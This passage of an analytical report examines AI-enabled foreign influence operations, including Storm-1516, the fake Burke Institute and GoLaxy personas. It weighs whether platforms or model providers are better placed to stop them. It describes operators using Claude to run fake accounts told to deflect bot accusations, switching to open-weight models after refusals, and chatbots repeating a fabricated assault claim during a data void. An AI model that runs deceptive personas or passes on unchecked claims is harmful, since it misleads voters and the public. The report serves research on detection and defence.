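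Inauthentic accounts may have written some of the posts. Warren and colleagues removed the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers, where bots are most common, and found similar or larger effects. The Google searches also suggest that real people were curious. A harder problem is that these 11 stories made up only 17% of the operation's known output in the period. The researchers estimate that the whole campaign influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion on its chosen topics, but this assumes that the other stories did equally well. Investigators are also less likely to have heard of stories that nobody repeated.

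The study fits the Fish Food case, where the account that posted a tweet seemed to matter much more than who wrote it. Storm-1516 pays influencers and so reaches an audience that many AI-enabled networks never build. But no similar stories were released without influencers, so nobody can say how much of the effect the influencers caused. The study also doesn't measure AI's contribution, and an influencer can spread a story just as well if a person wrote it.

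Counts of posts and searches do not measure belief. A post containing "Bugatti" might repeat the story, mock it or debunk it, and someone who searches for it may be checking whether it is true. Warren and colleagues reply that an operation can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs, because politicians pay attention to what their supporters discuss. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. This shows the story reached a legislator, but not that it changed a vote.

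The earlier field studies may well have found no effect because they compared people who saw the original propaganda with people who did not. Someone who heard the story from a friend in different words counted as unexposed, so the comparison missed any effect on that person. Low engagement with an operation's own posts can be misleading too, because it doesn't count people who hear the story secondhand.

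### Operations that do not need likes

Some operators care more about looking credible than about reaching an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote. Its website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian food scientist.

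Typical posts about the institute got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three, but argued that the infrastructure mattered more than the audience because the operators could build on it later. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, agrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. At least three of the Council's current and former experts were on the institute's list, and none had heard of it. Brandt also cites Meta's finding that the operators tried to plant fabricated papers on real academic platforms. Such a paper could matter even with only a few readers, if one of them is a journalist looking for a source.

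AI did little to create this appearance of authority. OpenAI found that ChatGPT wrote posts and comments advertising the institute, but not the articles on its website. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) covers another Russian front, a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees produced much of the centre's research themselves, apparently without knowing they worked for Russians.

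Likes are also a poor measure when the aim is to silence critics. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* makes this point about the Chinese group behind the campaign against Takaichi. The group's reports describe filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and pressuring their families. An operation that gets an exile to stop posting has worked, even if nobody liked its posts. OpenAI suggests judging such operations by their institutional capacity, which here meant hundreds of operators and thousands of accounts.

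By DiResta's rule, the number of operators and the quality of a fake institute's website are evidence of effort, not impact. Anyone who rejects likes as a measure of impact still has to propose a better one and collect the evidence. For the Burke Institute, researchers could look for journalists or officials who cited its index, or journals that accepted its papers. OpenAI saw signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. For a campaign against dissidents, researchers could count suspended accounts, check whether the targets posted less, and interview them.

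Assuming an effect without this evidence can do harm. Of the 200,000 Chinese accounts that X announced in August 2026, only about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, and Linvill found that the network had essentially no audience. Yet DiResta reports that politicians were already blaming all 200,000 for opposition to data centres. That gives them an excuse to ignore Americans who are worried about their electricity bills. DiResta still thinks platforms should remove failed networks before the accounts have time to look legitimate.

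### Personas run by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of answering one prompt at a time. In principle, an agent could run a fake persona by itself, choosing whom to approach, when to reply and what to say. An operation that used agents to hold thousands of conversations might change people's minds even if none of its posts were popular.

The best-known evidence that someone is building this comes from internal documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that works closely with the government. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described the documents in 2025. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters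 AI-powered era*, the personas can adapt their messages to particular audiences, and GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress.

Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims. Even if the documents are genuine, a profile of a member of Congress does not show that anyone used it. The documents link GoLaxy to operations around Hong Kong's 2020 security law and Taiwan's 2024 election. They also mention a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek released its first open reasoning model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted. So GoLaxy may have run those operations, but not with its most advanced tools.

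There is firmer evidence of a more limited kind of automation. Candid.Technology reported that Anthropic had found a firm selling influence operations to clients and using Claude to write posts and decide when its fake accounts should comment, like or share. The accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when anyone accused them of being bots. Anthropic could observe this directly, whereas a leaked document only describes what a system is supposed to do. The case shows that a model can take over the daily management of fake accounts, but not that the accounts persuaded anyone or did better than human staff would have.

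Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* finds a similar shift in data from X for 2024 to 2026. Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts were behaving more like people instead of flooding the platform with low-quality posts. Two Six is a contractor that develops its own detection methods. Its finding is about how accounts behave, so it cannot show whether an AI agent or a person was running them.

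DiResta (2026) discusses these newer uses in an October essay, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova has used it to produce articles. AI now helps with strategy as well as writing, which goes beyond most of what was forecast in 2023. DiResta accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

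## Is the chokepoint the distribution platform or the model provider?

The chokepoint of an influence operation is the stage at which outsiders can stop it most effectively. Goldstein and colleagues considered four stages in 2023 without choosing one. Much of the argument since then concerns two kinds of company. Distribution platforms, such as X, Facebook and TikTok, carry content to an audience and can delete posts, close accounts or show the content to fewer people. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can refuse an operator's requests or close the operator's account before there is anything to post.

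### Audiences are scarcer than text

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the platforms matter more. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), they argue that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but gives propagandists no new abilities, because the bottleneck has always been distribution. They had already applied this reasoning to LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to researchers on request and that was leaked a week later. Many experts feared a wave of misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that producing disinformation already cost very little. They made the point again after the 2024 elections, in an essay on the Social Science Research Council's website.

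In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also calls distribution the hard part, since a propagandist needs some fake accounts to post the material and others to boost it. But he doesn't dismiss production, because he expects lower costs to bring more countries into the business.

A platform that removes an established account may take away what the operator would find hardest to replace. A new post costs a few cents, but an account with 600,000 followers, like the one behind Fish Food's most-viewed tweet, may take years to build. Operators' priorities support this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The system managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and its builders worked hard to make them look established and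 keep them from being caught.

Platforms also decide what to recommend. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied Facebook pages that posted large numbers of AI-generated images. Facebook was showing the images, unlabelled, to people who did not follow the pages, and one such post reached 40 million views. The pages belonged mostly to spammers and scammers who seemed to want money or followers, so this is not direct evidence about propaganda, but a ranking system that rewards engagement could presumably spread a political image the same way. The platform also has a reason to hesitate to limit such posts, because popular posts keep people on the site whoever made them.

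DiResta also notes that platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. These signals let a platform link accounts whose posts have no wording in common, which is useful now that a language model can phrase every post differently. The method works regardless of which model wrote the posts, or whether a person did.

### What model providers can see

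Anthropic points out that a social media company usually first sees an operation when its content is already circulating, whereas a model provider may see the operators choosing targets and writing drafts. Providers also see documents that nobody meant to publish, including staff contracts and instructions for running personas. They can also use one part of an operation to find the rest, as OpenAI did when it started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the whole of the fake Burke Institute.

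One of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's report shows how much a provider can learn from a single customer. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to write political stories for about 70 fake news websites. The sites, which had invented journalists with matching X accounts, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The sites' politics seemed to depend on who was paying, and Claude would rewrite the same real news story with opposite slants for different audiences. To readers, the sites looked like dozens of small newsrooms that disagreed with one another, but Anthropic traced them all to one Claude account. It closed the account and published identifying details so that other companies could act.

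Anthropic says that it disrupted the network early, before it could build a real audience, and puts it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. But the disruption was not very early. LKM registered the domains in mid-2025, and on 11 September that year the sites revealed their connection by publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers only operations that it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had several months to find readers and mostly failed. Anthropic may have prevented it from growing, but many similar networks have attracted no readers even when no model provider intervened.

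### What happened after ChatGPT refused

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, is a better test. The plan that the user gave ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 had six parts, including sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. The progress report at the end of the month included every part except the praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia, so the refusal delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

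OpenAI found that the campaign's posts did not appear to come from its models. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators presumably used another image generator. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the wider operation ran on its own computers, so no provider received those requests or could refuse them.

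The platforms seem to have done more damage than the model provider by removing almost 200 of the campaign's accounts. The operators reported that figure to their superiors, and staff rarely exaggerate their losses in such reports, though they might do so to excuse poor results.

Refusals achieve little because an operator can switch to an open-weight model for slightly more money. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists* considers whether providers could deter propagandists by training models to refuse malicious requests, which would lower the share of usable drafts. In the earlier example, checking a draft costs 8 cents and half the drafts are usable, so each post costs 16 cents. If an open-weight model is 90% as good, 45% of its drafts are usable, and an operator who switches to it pays 8/0.45, or 17.8 cents a post. Refusals therefore cannot add more than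 1.8 cents to the cost of a post, or about $178,000 over ten million posts, however strict the monitored model becomes. Writing by hand costs 40 cents a post, so the operator has no reason to go back to it.

This applies to short posts. Providers may have more power over harder work, such as running hundreds of personas for months, if open-weight models do that work badly enough.

Some operators don't need another model. One in Bangladesh, who mass-produced fake news for rural audiences, went through 29 Claude accounts. Providers can respond by warning each other, and Anthropic discovered a political operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender. This was a small success, because the Kenyan posts had reached nobody outside the operator's own network. Such tips don't help once an operator moves to a model on a private computer.

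### How platforms use their advantage

In August 2026, X announced that it had identified 200,000 Chinese accounts. According to DiResta, this was X's first public takedown in years. Readers could infer that X had removed the accounts, but X said only that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, and Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what X would do. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X had given no figures for reach and had not explained what the vast majority of the accounts were doing.

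OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* had already described a campaign against American data centres, probably run from China. X did not publish enough for outsiders to tell whether it had found the same operators. An independent check would have been especially useful because Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

Researchers used to get the data for such checks. From 2019 to 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns, and platforms often handed over the posts they had removed. Each platform had the technical evidence but could see only its own service. DiResta and her colleagues could follow the same operators across several services, and their findings sometimes did not support the platform's description of a network. Twitter released its data on the six midterm networks on 26 October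 2022, and Musk bought the company the next day. The Observatory later closed, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. She is defending work she helped to run, but X's short statement illustrates the problem well.

Platforms must also be willing to use their powers. In early 2024, the Press Herald quoted DiResta as saying that Twitter did not seem to be addressing even the networks other companies had identified.

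ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026*, published in October, found that the problem went beyond X. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok had all built AI into their services, some of it only months before the midterms, while saying little about how it worked or how far it had replaced human reviewers. They had also cut back fact-checking and safety teams in favour of automated systems and user ratings. Vetted researchers in the European Union have a legal right to platform data, but those in the United States depend on the companies' goodwill. Because ISD assessed preparations, its review cannot show that the platforms missed more operations as a result, but it does show that outsiders would struggle to find out whether they had.

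Some audiences are also beyond the platforms' reach, because deleting social media accounts does not take a radio station off the air. Among Anthropic's nine cases, state media, including radio, reached the widest real audiences. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital that had links to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic removed the operator's account after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, but the station dates from 2017 and had operated for years without Claude.

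### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who said in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026) that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had been "a great teacher". A detection tool rated the footage more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

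Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that often pays influencers to spread its stories. She adds that the video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Shalev (2026) writes in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that 15 bots shared the video at once and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. Brandt does not mention this, and Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan. If Shalev is right, much of the video's audience may have come from an account that X had less reason to suspend.

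The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. An accurate answer needed to explain that the accusation itself was fabricated, and hardly anyone had yet reported that. When Lead Stories searched two news services that day, it found no coverage of the claim by established outlets. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and propagandists exploited data voids in search engines years before chatbots existed.

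Google and Microsoft are model providers, but here they acted as distributors, whether or not their models had helped to make the video. Storm-1516 did not need an account with either company, because it could put a claim online and AI tools connected to the web would pass it on to people who asked. A model without web access could not have repeated a story that was one day old, so only providers whose models search the web need a distributor's remedies as well as a provider's. Refusing to write propaganda would not have helped, and neither would suspending the X account once the claim had spread. Brandt wants AI companies to warn users when an answer rests on few or weak sources. Companies can also withhold the answer. After NPR showed Microsoft some questions that its search summaries had got wrong, summaries stopped appearing for those questions.

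Brandt argues that AI answers gave the claim more authority than a post would have and helped it reach a much broader audience. The added authority is plausible, but nobody has shown that the audience was broader, because NewsGuard tested only what the tools told its own staff. The false answers may have reached a few dozen voters or hundreds of thousands. To estimate the number, researchers would need to know how many people asked about Talarico, how many of them got an AI answer, what share of those answers repeated the claim, and how long the errors lasted. Only Google and Microsoft have the logs, and neither replied to NewsGuard.

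The tools usually perform better than this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard in July, in which six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. AI summaries on search pages did worse than either, and Bing's failed in most cases.

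But NewsGuard had chosen stories that it had already fact-checked. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The two studies used different models and scoring, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that AI tools are most likely to spread a false story in the hours before anyone has checked it, which is also when a fake video gets most of its views.

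### No single chokepoint

OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that operators seldom use only one platform and do not always use only one model. That fits these cases better than either side's argument does. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that audiences are harder to replace than text, which makes platforms the better place to stop most networks of fake accounts. Platforms may not act, though, as X's record shows. Operators can easily get round a provider's ban, but the provider may be the only company that knows 70 websites have the same owner.

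A lot depends on whether companies act on what others find. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and a research project led it to the radio station in Bangui. In September, Anthropic published a sample of the French network's fake news sites and their matching X accounts. Researchers can test whether X acted on that information by checking how many of those accounts are still posting.
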